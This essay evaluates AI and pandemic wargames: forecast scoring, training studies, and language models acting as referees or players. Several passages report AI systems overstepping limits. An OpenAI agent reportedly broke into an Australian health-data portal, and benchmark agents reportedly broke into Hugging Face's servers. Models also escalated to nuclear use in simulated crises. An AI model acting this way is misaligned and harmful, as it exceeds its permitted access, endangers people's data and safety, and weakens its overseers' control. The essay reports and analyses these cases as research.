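Many of the same problems appeared in the response to Covid-19. For its review *Biodefense* (2021), GAO, Congress's auditor, interviewed officials in ten states about the early response. Eight reported trouble coordinating health and emergency agencies, particularly over supplies, and all ten reported problems with information. HHS told GAO that it hadn't been able to act on the findings of Crimson Contagion because it was busy with Covid-19. In March 2020, seven months after the exercise had raised the question of who should lead, the government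 adapted its pandemic plan to create a White House task force and set out how HHS and the disaster agency FEMA could share the lead.

HHS, unlike McNamara, accepted the warning. The outbreak came about four and a half months after the exercise, which left HHS enough time to rewrite a plan but not to build a mask industry. Lack of time only partly explains why weaknesses persisted. GAO counted 74 exercises about biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. In a sample of 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, it found 155 weaknesses that affected several departments, including 54 in coordination and 52 in handling information. The departments did not routinely review these results together, so they kept finding the same faults.

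The large number of exercises also makes Crimson Contagion look less prophetic. At least 22 of the 74 dealt with influenza, or about two a year, so any pandemic was likely to arrive soon after one of them. Another 24 dealt with deliberate attacks, and few people outside the field remember those.

The exercise also missed some problems. Its scenario started with travellers flying home from China, but HHS never practised bringing Americans back during a pandemic. HHS staff were confused about who was in charge when the first evacuation flight from Wuhan landed.

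### AI exercises and the events of 2026

The AI games discussed here took place before the events in the table. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found their patterns in games that ended in July 2024, and Smith and colleagues published RAND's results on rogue AI in October 2025.

| Pattern in the exercises | Event | Degree of match |
|---|---|---|
| The US government and AI companies argue over autonomous weapons, then strike a deal | The Pentagon and Anthropic went to court | Partial: the argument matches, but the ending doesn't |
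| Cooperation is hard and usually has to come from above | The American and Chinese presidents began talks on AI | Partial: leaders started the talks, but have published no binding agreement |
| Companies promise safety but put speed first | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Poor |
| Governments can't find out quickly who is behind an AI attack | Australia learned in September of a breach by an OpenAI agent in June | Partial: the news was slow, but the culprit was not a mystery |
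| Governments react to harm after it happens | Australia planned tougher AI rules after that breach | Good, but almost any year would supply a match |

The weapons dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government wouldn't use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Courts have disagreed about the issue, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

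The dispute could still end in a deal, as such disputes often did in the games, and the games would then match events well rather than partly. Because each turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years, a game could skip a lawsuit and record only the settlement. But no team plays the courts, which in this case have strongly influenced what each side can demand.

The talks between the United States and China are harder to score. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that, after a summit, the US had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the US treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned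 this agreement.

Leaders did start this cooperation, but only governments can make agreements between countries, so that was to be expected. In the games, cooperation started by leaders was mostly between a government and its own companies. A closer comparison is the games' finding that international agreements were rare and teams often broke them. It's too early to say whether this agreement will hold. The incident channel partly meets the RAND players' wish for a direct line to Beijing.

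Anthropic's delay looks like a clear failure for the games. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would postpone the training run to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

A defender of the games could reply that Anthropic, like the players, left this work until late. The AI Futures Project also estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The games' strongest result, that no team waited once it was ready to deploy transformative AI, concerns a decision that no real company is known to have faced. But the delay is still evidence against the broader claim,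 because a company in a race chose to give up time.

The Australian case best matches what RAND's players said about depending on companies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for health insurance data in June, and that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Smith and colleagues' players wanted faster technical analysis to identify an attacker, but Australia mainly lacked a prompt report from the company. A rule requiring prompt reports might have helped more than a better forensic laboratory.

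### Why the comparison is weak

The exercises got one of five patterns right (20%) if only the good match counts, and four of five (80%) if partial matches count too. Both scores use the same events, so the result depends mostly on how generously the marker treats partial matches.

The patterns are too vague for a better test, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues never say what would happen in the world by a certain date. They didn't present the patterns as predictions, so it would be unfair to blame them for this. But a reader who already knows what happened can choose events that fit or events that don't, so five other events from the same year could have given a different score.

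A match also proves little if anyone could have predicted the event without a game. Google's staff protested against a Pentagon AI contract in 2018, so people already had good reason to expect more disputes over military AI. The pattern also included a deal between the two sides, which was more surprising but hasn't happened so far.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with a public list of questions, written before anyone plays. Each question, such as "Will the Pentagon and Anthropic sign an agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2027?", needs a date and a rule for deciding the answer. The scenario should begin from the present, because no one can check forecasts about a fictional crisis that never happens. Someone who didn't design the exercise should referee it, and people who haven't seen the forecasts should decide the answers.

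The researchers would randomly split the recruits in two. Half would play in groups, and half would read the same briefing, discuss it for the same length of time and give a probability. If eight groups out of ten signed an agreement, Armstrong's method would make the exercise's forecast 80%. Suppose the readers say 50%. A common way to score forecasts, the *Brier score*, squares the gap between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

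| | The exercise (80%) | The readers (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| They sign | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| They don't sign | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The exercise scores better than the readers when it's right, but worse by a much larger margin when it's wrong. Over many questions like this one, it would score better overall only if the event happened more than 65% of the time.

One question can't settle which method is better. If the exercise does better than the readers on 70% of questions, researchers would need about 50 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it does better on only 60%, they would need about 200. Ten scenarios with five questions each would supply 50, but that is probably too few because questions about the same scenario aren't fully independent. With ten groups per scenario, even this would take 100 sessions. That is a big project, but RAND has already run AGI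 games on that scale.

Warnings that people act on need to be scored differently. If the government had read the Crimson Contagion report and built mask factories in time, the predicted shortage wouldn't have happened, and the exercise would have been counted as wrong under a simple scoring system. Designers can avoid this by writing conditional forecasts, such as "if nobody pays for new factories, hospitals will run short of masks", and scoring them only if the condition is met.

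Testing whether exercises find gaps is easier. Half of a group of officials could rehearse a crisis while the other half read the plans for the same number of hours, and both halves would list what is missing. After the next real incident, judges would check which list contained more of the failures. If each listed gap also had a deadline and a named person responsible for fixing it, the judges could distinguish failures the exercise had missed from warnings the government had ignored.

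## Does playing improve strategic judgement?

An exercise that forecasts badly could still leave its players better prepared. An official who plays a game about a runaway AI model may learn something new, such as which agency can order a data centre to shut down. Her attitude may change, so that she worries more about AI, or she may feel more confident about handling a crisis. She may also make better decisions in a different crisis six months later. Only this last effect is better strategic judgement, and the others can occur without it.

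There is some evidence about what players of AI games think they have learned, but no study seems to have tested their later decisions.

### What players say they learned

CSER says that players of Intelligence Rising fill in surveys before and after the game, and that the facilitator assesses each session. But the evaluation by Lara Mani and others that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) announced doesn't seem to have appeared, so there are apparently no published results on what the players learned. In 2020 Avin and colleagues called role-play a promising way to train people to think about AI, but they based this on preliminary findings.

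A smaller game does have published results. *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education* (Palha, Bouwer and colleagues) describes a game about AI ethics that 30 people played one afternoon in Amsterdam, most of them as countries, companies, journalists or an activist. Many of the 28 who answered a questionnaire called the game immersive and a good way to meet other points of view, while some found it overwhelming or struggled with the rules. But participants reported how much they thought they had learned and weren't tested, and there was no comparison group that spent the afternoon in a seminar.

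One player in Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* remarked that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to chase. This is more interesting than the ratings because the player had apparently noticed it during the game, though a lecturer could have made the same point. Noticing such things firsthand may be the best reason to play instead of reading. The remark doesn't show whether the player will resist the next time real money is at stake.

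A much larger game-based course taught AI literacy to 4,898 first-year undergraduates. Surveys before and after the course showed gains in most areas, but the gain in ethical learning was small enough to be due to chance. The analysis used 311 valid responses, equal to about 6% of the students, and the most bored students probably didn't answer.

Longer games may not teach more. One player who had tried both a 90-minute AI game and an AI Futures exercise of more than six hours thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from the short one. This is one person's impression, and players have less to learn from a second game on the same subject. Organisers could easily test whether longer games teach more, and they should before asking officials for a whole day.

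### An hour that changed people's minds

The most careful measurements of attitude and confidence come from an event that did not include a game. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk, Kestin put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. Both surveys asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

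Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
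| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups had started with similar estimates, so an hour of argument moved the newcomers' estimates away from the experts'. Ten experts are too few to prove much, and only two of them changed their answers.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence grew most among those who had known only a little about the subject. People who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent speaker could make people feel they understand a subject when they don't, and the survey results fit either explanation. The survey had no comparison group, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree.

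Players can learn from an exercise and still make worse forecasts afterwards if their confidence rises too much. Suppose a player answers yes-or-no questions about how rival companies will behave. Before the exercise, she is right 60% of the time and gives her answers a 60% chance of being right. Afterwards, she is right 65% of the time but gives them an 85% chance. Her Brier score worsens from 0.24 to about 0.27 (lower is better), even though she is right more often. An evaluation of an AI exercise should therefore ask players some questions with checkable answers and have them say how sure they are.

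### Animal advocates in an AI race

Some players learn that they have no plan. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour game held in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how the future will treat all sentient beings, had adapted it from the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. The participants played governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, advocates, funders and the media.

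The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates campaigned hard against it in Africa, but the chicken was cheap and plentiful, and consumers barely reacted. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Vegan staff at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and briefly won. Then American laboratories built AGI, which could do the strikers' jobs, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

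As the United States and China moved towards war, governments wanted cheap, reliable food and gave little attention to welfare. This helped alternative protein makers, though, because many countries outside the US began to treat their industry as strategic. Some employees of AI companies also became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars.

One participant said, "The game made me sad." Another called the animal groups "woefully underprepared" and thought they should have worked out a strategy before playing, so that the game could test it. A third wanted the movement to focus on what will work in the next five years instead of what worked in the last ten. Some saw room to cooperate with farming technology companies on reducing suffering, though relying on that alone felt unsatisfying. In a future game, the organisers would make players spend more of their actions on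 animals, because the AI race had dominated this one.

That last change affects how far to trust the lessons. Both runs of the animal game used the mechanics of an exercise about great-power conflict, which may help explain why both ended with great powers in conflict and animals forgotten, a result one participant found striking. The game also gave campaigns that normally take years only four rounds to work, which is partly why Sentient Futures concludes that ordinary campaigning lacked time to mature.

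Sentient Futures also concludes that the movement should build relationships with AI companies and that making powerful enemies could threaten all its work. This may be sensible, but the strike failed because the game's AGI could replace staff immediately and because whoever played the government chose to intervene. A group that gave up on strikes because of this game would be relying on one improvised story. Sentient Futures says the game was not a prediction and was only as good as the players' understanding of their characters.

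The participants' complaint about preparation is much safer to act on, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the scenario was.

### Training against an expert panel

Military decision games have a much longer history than games about AI, but the evidence that they work is not much better. Biggs and Anderson find little evidence that decision games develop players' thinking skills, and consider it an open question whether skills from a game carry over to combat. They think instructors often go straight to having experts debate the players' plans, which leaves beginners to work out general principles from particular solutions. They would have instructors first show beginners a model answer, then check that the beginners' plans are complete, then compare their choices with an expert's. Instructors would then change the situation and ask again before moving on to the debate.

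The comparison with experts is the part that researchers have studied best. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a method that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues later named *ShadowBox*. It goes like this:

1. A panel of experts works through a scenario, ranks the options at each decision point and explains its reasons.
2. A trainee reads the same scenario, ranks the same options and writes down their own reasons.
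3. The trainee sees the panel's ranking and reasons, including a minority view where the experts disagreed.
4. The trainee writes down what the experts noticed that they had missed.

The trainee may have to rank actions, goals, warning signs or pieces of information to look for. ShadowBox resembles the situational judgement tests that employers use to choose people, but Klein argues in *Situational Judgement Tests vs. ShadowBox* that the likeness is superficial, because a ShadowBox trainee is supposed to learn from the panel's reasons.

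In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) report two of their studies and an earlier one by Hintze. Their own studies were about soldiers' encounters with civilians, such as calming a crowd after Marines have accidentally injured three children.

| | New York State fire officers | US Marines | US Army lieutenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | About 60 | 30 |
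| Training | One day, with Hintze leading discussion | About three hours, with no discussion | 47 minutes on average, alone with a tablet |
| Comparison group | Same scenarios, no expert feedback | Same scenarios, no expert feedback | None |
| Result on the last scenario | Score of 86.9 with feedback, 73.6 without | Chose the panel's favourite 59% of the time with feedback, 44% without | Chose the panel's favourite 58% of the time, up from 48% on the first scenario |
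| Effect size | Not given | 0.63 | 0.38 |

The effect size is the difference in average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect size of 0.63 means that a Marine picked at random from the feedback group would outscore one picked at random from the other group about two times in three. Each scenario had three or four decision points, so feedback added about half a match per Marine.

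The Marine study is the more convincing of the two because both groups did the same scenarios and wrote down their reasons. However, Klein and Borders describe the assignment as random, even though all the Marines who got feedback were at one base and the others came from two. This flaw probably matters little, because the groups started with similar scores.

The Marines who received no feedback are the most relevant group for AI games. They spent three hours working through four scenarios, and 17 of the 31 agreed with the expert panel less on the last scenario than on the first. Practice alone didn't bring them closer to the experts. Someone who plays an AI branching game alone and gets no feedback afterwards is in much the same position, except that they may also have seen an ending that the game's author made up.

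None of these studies measured how well people did their jobs afterwards. Klein and Borders acknowledge this, and hoped to follow nurses from university into hospitals to find out. They also believe an ordinary tactical decision game teaches more than ShadowBox if a skilled facilitator runs it for a small group. They have no data on this, and have seen mediocre facilitators get disappointing results.

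### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

Learning to agree with a panel of experts improves a trainee's judgement only if the panel is right. For the Marines, Klein and Borders recruited eight experts but dropped five because their answers didn't fit the approach the training was meant to teach, winning civilians' trust. The trainees' scores therefore measure how far they adopted that approach.

It was reasonable to drop the five experts, because they had plenty of combat experience but little experience of working cooperatively with civilians. A separate interview study of 41 police officers and military personnel had found that those who were good at such encounters tried to build trust from start to finish. The researchers therefore had evidence from outside the panel about who was good at the task. An AI-risk trainer who dropped the five least worried experts, or the five most worried,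 would have no such evidence, but the trainees' scores would still rise.

Expertise normally comes from long practice. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many. Chess players also find out within hours whether a plan was bad. Nobody can practise handling AI catastrophes in this way, and someone who played an AI tabletop every month for a decade would mostly get better at the game itself.

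Biggs and Anderson discuss a milder version of the problem in drone warfare, which is so new that some of the foremost experts may be people with experience of the war between Russia and Ukraine, even if that experience is brief. The standard for an expert has to be lower in a new field.

An AI panel could still use people who have done parts of the job:

- for stopping a model from spreading, engineers who have driven intruders out of a large network;
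- for judging whether a model is deceiving its testers, researchers who have investigated models that misbehaved;
- for a joint halt with a rival, diplomats who have negotiated inspections;
- for telling the public what to do, officials who have managed evacuations.

Each panel member would answer only the decision points that match their experience. Even then, the engineer has probably never faced an intruder cleverer than the whole response team, so the panel should explain where that experience no longer applies when it gives its reasons. Biggs and Anderson advise starting beginners on scenarios where the experts agree. For AI, that suggests players should practise isolating a network long before they are asked whether to race China. Where experts disagree, as they do about the race, a trainer could show two panels' reasons side by side and leave out the score.

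A study of whether this works could use the Marine study's design with a better final test. Researchers would randomly assign officials to play an AI scenario with expert feedback, play it without feedback, or read and discuss the same material. A month later, everyone would face a new scenario, and judges who didn't know which group each official came from would score their reasoning. The study would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among the Marines. It would need more if participants played together, because everyone in a session shares the same events. Organisations that have already run dozens of sessions could run a study of this size.

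### Teaching and persuading

Several designers openly want to change players' minds. Before Intelligence Rising, Shahar Avin worked on a version of the computer strategy game Civilization in which players try to build a smarter-than-human AI while the risk of a rogue AI grows. MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat* reports that he saw it partly as outreach and knew it might feed people's fears, but said that players see both the danger and the tools they have to reduce it.

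That is a decent answer to the worry about fear, since people who can see something useful to do are less likely to despair, but it doesn't address whether what players learn is accurate. In Avin's game, only safety research lowers the risk, so a player could leave convinced that enough spending on research will solve the problem, which may be as wrong as believing that nothing will.

Vivid practice can also teach the wrong reaction. *Rehearsing the Future*, which introduces a crisis game run by an AI, claims that play develops "muscle memory" for decisions under uncertainty. Muscle memory is useful in a fire drill because the exits don't move. But someone whose only rehearsal was RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which the attacker turns out to be a rogue AI, might be too slow to suspect a foreign government when one is responsible. Playing scenarios with different culprits would help.

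These games can also persuade people who have never played them. Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition in AI. But the game can't independently confirm a danger that its designers wanted to draw attention to.

One way to tell training from persuasion is to ask what the designer would count as a failure. Suppose a player understands every argument in the game and can explain how a race leads to disaster, but leaves less worried than before because they found one step unconvincing. A designer who wants to train people should count that as a success, while one who wants to persuade them would count it as a failure. The second designer could fairly reply that most people have barely thought about the danger, and that stating the aim, as CSER does, is more honest than pretending to have none. Stating the aim does help, and it is fine to persuade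 people with good reasons. The problem arises when players are persuaded by an ending that came from a dice roll or a referee's ruling, because they will remember the ending long after they forget what caused it.

### What the debrief is for

In the debrief, the facilitator should help the players work out whether each turning point came from the script, a die roll, a referee's judgement or a player's choice. In the animal exercise, they would ask who decided that AGI could replace the strikers so quickly, and what the advocates would have done if replacing them had taken two years.

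Players should also look for their own mistakes before anyone points them out. Klein and Borders trace this part of ShadowBox to work Bloom and Broder published in 1950 on college students who did badly on multiple-choice tests. These students read records of successful students thinking aloud, and their scores rose even though the researchers didn't tell them what to do differently.

The facilitator can then change one fact and ask the players to decide again, or use what Biggs and Anderson call premortem thinking, in which players imagine that their plan has failed and explain why. A group that delayed a dangerous model might have to explain why the delay made things worse. If nobody can, the group probably hasn't thought much about the rival.

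Finally, the facilitator should ask what evidence from outside the game supports each lesson the players draw. Someone can check "Our agency has no way to reach the company at night" with a phone call the next morning, but "China will always cheat" may only describe how one person played China.

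## Can language models referee or play these exercises?

Most of these exercises need a facilitator and a roomful of people, or an author who writes every page in advance. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can take over some of this work by writing the next page after the player chooses, deciding whether an action succeeds, and playing the rival company or foreign government.

An author who never merges branches may have to write thousands of pages, but a model only has to write the few that a particular player reads. The player can also type any action instead of choosing from a menu, and the model will respond to it.

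Language models also make play much faster. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) introduced a free system called Snow Globe and had it run a tabletop exercise about an incident involving AI. Players draw an incident at random, then a series of complications, and describe their response to each. A small group needs 20 minutes or more, while Snow Globe finished in under a minute on an ordinary graphics chip. At those speeds, 1,000 games would take a group at least 333 hours and the program under 17. However, one model stood in for the whole group, so the automated version included no disagreement between players.

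### Writing the story during play

In one free online exercise, the player picks a role in an election crisis caused by misinformation. They have limited resources and must pursue secret objectives without losing the public's trust. An AI game master tells the story, plays all the other characters and decides the results of the player's choices. The exercise's builders met in India in 2025 and wanted to give more people a kind of practice that mostly reaches army officers, senior managers and policymakers.

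The results are hard to interpret because one model referees, plays the other characters and tells the story. If the election commission turns down a request for help, the model may have ruled that the request was weak, played the commission as stubborn, or added a setback to keep the story moving. The makers ask whether an AI should do the scoring and whether one player can reproduce what happens in a group. They suggest combining the game with in-person exercises.

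SAGE (Solo/AI Game Experience) is a series of single-player national security games by Tom Nagle, founder of the wargaming platform WarPaths. Each turn, the player reads several paragraphs of scenario, intelligence and media reports, checks a set of trackers and decides what to do. Wargaming Weekly reviewed SAGE on 4 December 2026, while it was still in beta testing, under the title *Am I ready to run NATO after playing these AI-powered solo wargames?* The reviewer, who had no military background, had played five free games in about a month. They say they struggled at first partly because they briefly tried to write their own orders for high-level NATO operations.

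Free text suits players who already know what a commander can order. A beginner may learn more from a list, so a designer could offer three suggestions and a blank line. The blank line would also show how often players want to do something the suggestions left out.

A cautious designer could use the model only to write material before play. The US Army War College uses language models to create detailed scenarios for its wargames, according to War Room (2026), and an instructor who reads such a scenario before class can correct its mistakes. In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre put AI into every part of an experimental wargame, according to its report *From Strategy to Code* (2025). That makes it hard to tell which uses of AI helped.

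### The same move, a different ruling

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistently models referee an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise has seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, and runs for six one-month turns. For every action, the player states the chance of success, the referee turns it into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 scripted actions from nine games, kept every die roll the same and changed only the referee.

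In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, left to judge for itself, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

Epstein then had each model rule on the same actions again. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| | Model adjusts a target set by the rules | Model sets the target itself |
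|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

When the models set their own targets, swapping one model for the other changed 17.5% of outcomes. That is only about three percentage points more than the models' own inconsistency would produce, and nine games are too few to confirm the difference. A designer who wants consistent rulings should therefore focus more on how much freedom to give the model than on which model to use.

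Small inconsistencies add up over a game. Suppose two players make the same eight moves and roll the same numbers, with Opus 5 as the referee. If the rulings are independent, the players' results will differ on at least one move about 75% of the time (1 − 0.841^8) when Opus sets its own targets, and about 21% of the time when it adjusts the rulebook's targets. In a real game, each difference would also change what happened next.

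A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because most of these reversals cancelled out, the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279, so comparing the totals would hide the disagreement. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and most of the AI referees changed how often that finding appeared.

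Epstein measured the consistency of rulings, not their accuracy. The rulebook in this test took its target from the player's own estimate, so a player could gain 20 percentage points just by claiming 80% instead of 60%. A model that sets its own target can reject the claim, but its rulings vary more. A table of odds written before play would avoid both problems, but whoever wrote it would need to know the odds.

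A persuasive player may also talk a model out of a rule that exists only in its instructions. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text adventure that prevents this by putting the rules in program code. One model translates what the player types into one of six permitted operations. The program works out the result, and a second model describes it without adding anything the player could act on. The program logs every translation, so a reviewer can check whether the first model distorted what the player meant.

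This design again limits players to a fixed menu of actions, though they may not notice. If an AI crisis game had an operation called "negotiate", and a player typed that they would phone a friend at the rival company, the game might treat the call as the start of formal talks. The game's author could at least find the mistake in the log and add the missing operation.

Epstein proposes that anyone who uses AI judges should publish a short statement of how the judging worked, how often the judge disagreed with itself and how many rulings each conclusion is based on. Officials should ask for at least this information before a game influences a policy. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies, reports that military organisations have already begun using language models in open-ended wargames to explore the consequences of real decisions.

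### Playing the other side

In 2024, *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with teams of national security experts in the same US–China crisis game. Many of the decisions matched, as Carnegie Council (2024) reports, but one model became more likely to open fire when instructed to avoid friendly casualties. Changing the simulated players' backgrounds did not affect the models' decisions, and some of the discussions they wrote between players were farcical.

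Hogan and Brennen found that descriptions of players did matter. They had models play the leaders of two imaginary countries that wanted the same province. Fighting broke out in one game out of 20 when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 out of 20 when both were told to pursue their aims even if that meant starting a war. The two studies are compatible, because following an order about war is much easier than working out how 20 years in the diplomatic service would affect someone's judgement.

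Those models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison with current ones. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the nearest successor, a game from November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, already dated by then, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and other senior military representatives from NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and lasted five turns, or about a day of simulated time.

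When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil, released staged footage and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. This split the allies between those who wanted to press on and those who urged restraint. The attachés and outside experts on Russia recognised the style but found the model too logical and measured. For example, it never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe partly blames the instructions, which penalised escalation.

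The game shows that even an old model can challenge experienced officials, which is useful in practice sessions. Its results can't be used to compare the model with a human opponent, because no person played Russia in the same scenario.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace people in open-ended games. Cohen's reasons are that a model doesn't arrive with a grudge against the facilitator, forgets differently from people, and draws on more information than any real official has. Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a secret. A designer can partly solve the secrecy problem by never giving the model the secret, as the text adventure does with the location of its target. The other objections are harder to answer. For example, a designer can write a grudge into the instructions, but the model would then be working from the designer's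 idea of how a grudge affects people.

A language model might be better suited than a person to playing the AI in these games. When Steven Adler played a superintelligence, he admitted that a real one would have had better plans. A language model may be no cleverer than he is, but it could show how one existing AI system responds to the situation. But it would be following instructions to play a part, so its behaviour in the game would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside the game.

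### Does the model, the prompt or the game cause escalation?

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons were in play in 95% of the games.

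League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected something similar from their own game, in which models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, without demonstrations. When they then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons.

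League and Dawson say Payne attributes escalation to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect that the game causes the escalation, especially through the goals it sets. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players typed their own moves while Payne's chose from a list, so they can't tell whether the goal or the list made the difference.

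They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one unchanging model, in four versions that vary whether there is a set goal and how players enter moves. With 75 runs of each version, researchers could compare 150 games with a set goal against 150 without one, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 50% to about 66%. The experiment would be inexpensive and is well worth doing.

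A prompt that restrains one model may have no effect on another. In Epstein's test, the choice of model and the freedom it had each made little difference to the average odds of success, but particular combinations of the two mattered more. When told to adjust the rulebook's target where the arguments justified it, Gemini kept the target in 93% of rulings and Opus in only 16%.

For games about AI risk, the safest lesson for now is that the goals a designer gives a model can shape the outcome. If the designer tells a model to "reach AGI before China", a race is unsurprising and shouldn't be reported as a finding.

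Models can also repeat history instead of reacting to the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Models have no historical AI catastrophe to repeat, but they may well have been trained on *AI 2027* and plenty of science fiction, and a rogue AI they portray might follow those plots. A designer could check for this by changing the scenario until the familiar plot no longer makes sense, then seeing whether the model follows it anyway.

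### A thousand runs of one model

League and Dawson compare running one model repeatedly to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The measured weight is very precise but still too high, because repetition doesn't remove the bias.

Suppose half of all real governments would isolate their data centres during an attack by a rogue AI, but a model playing the government does so 80% of the time. After ten runs, a researcher might see anything from five to ten isolations and would rightly be unsure of the rate. After 1,000 runs, the estimate would be 80%, give or take about 2.5 points. The extra runs would make the researcher far more confident in an estimate that is 30 points too high for real governments.

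A thousand runs of one model all share the same training, whereas ten officials with different careers have at least some different blind spots. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had models play countries in a dispute over Greenland, makes a similar point. Its results for "Denmark" describe how a model behaves when told to play Denmark, and are not reliable evidence about the Danish government. Relying on one company's model would also give a single view of world politics more influence.

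Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so four models could all overestimate how readily a government would shut down its data centres. Disagreement on a panel also doesn't reliably show where the problems are. Epstein recorded how far the four referees' ratings differed on each action, and the size of the difference did not predict which rulings were fragile.

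### What cheap runs are good for

Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that treating games played only by models as wargames is a "category error", because a wargame studies how people think. League and Dawson reply that human–AI teams may make strategic decisions in future, so the models' behaviour is worth studying too. Both views can be right, as long as nobody presents a model's decisions as a prediction of what a president would do.

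Supporters mostly claim that language models can help people explore many possible crises, which is more modest than claiming to predict them. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes running simulated crises hundreds of times under varied conditions to see how they escalate or settle down. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that an expensive human game usually has only one starting story, which can determine the result. In its example, China always wins if it starts fully mobilised while the United States starts out of position and divided.

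Fast model runs are most useful for testing combinations of assumptions about an AI race, because people rarely have time to test them all. League and Dawson think models can play hundreds of games in hours, so a designer could try each combination many times and find the few that change the ending. People could then play just those. The designer might miss a combination that matters to humans but not to the model, but without the model there would probably be no search at all.

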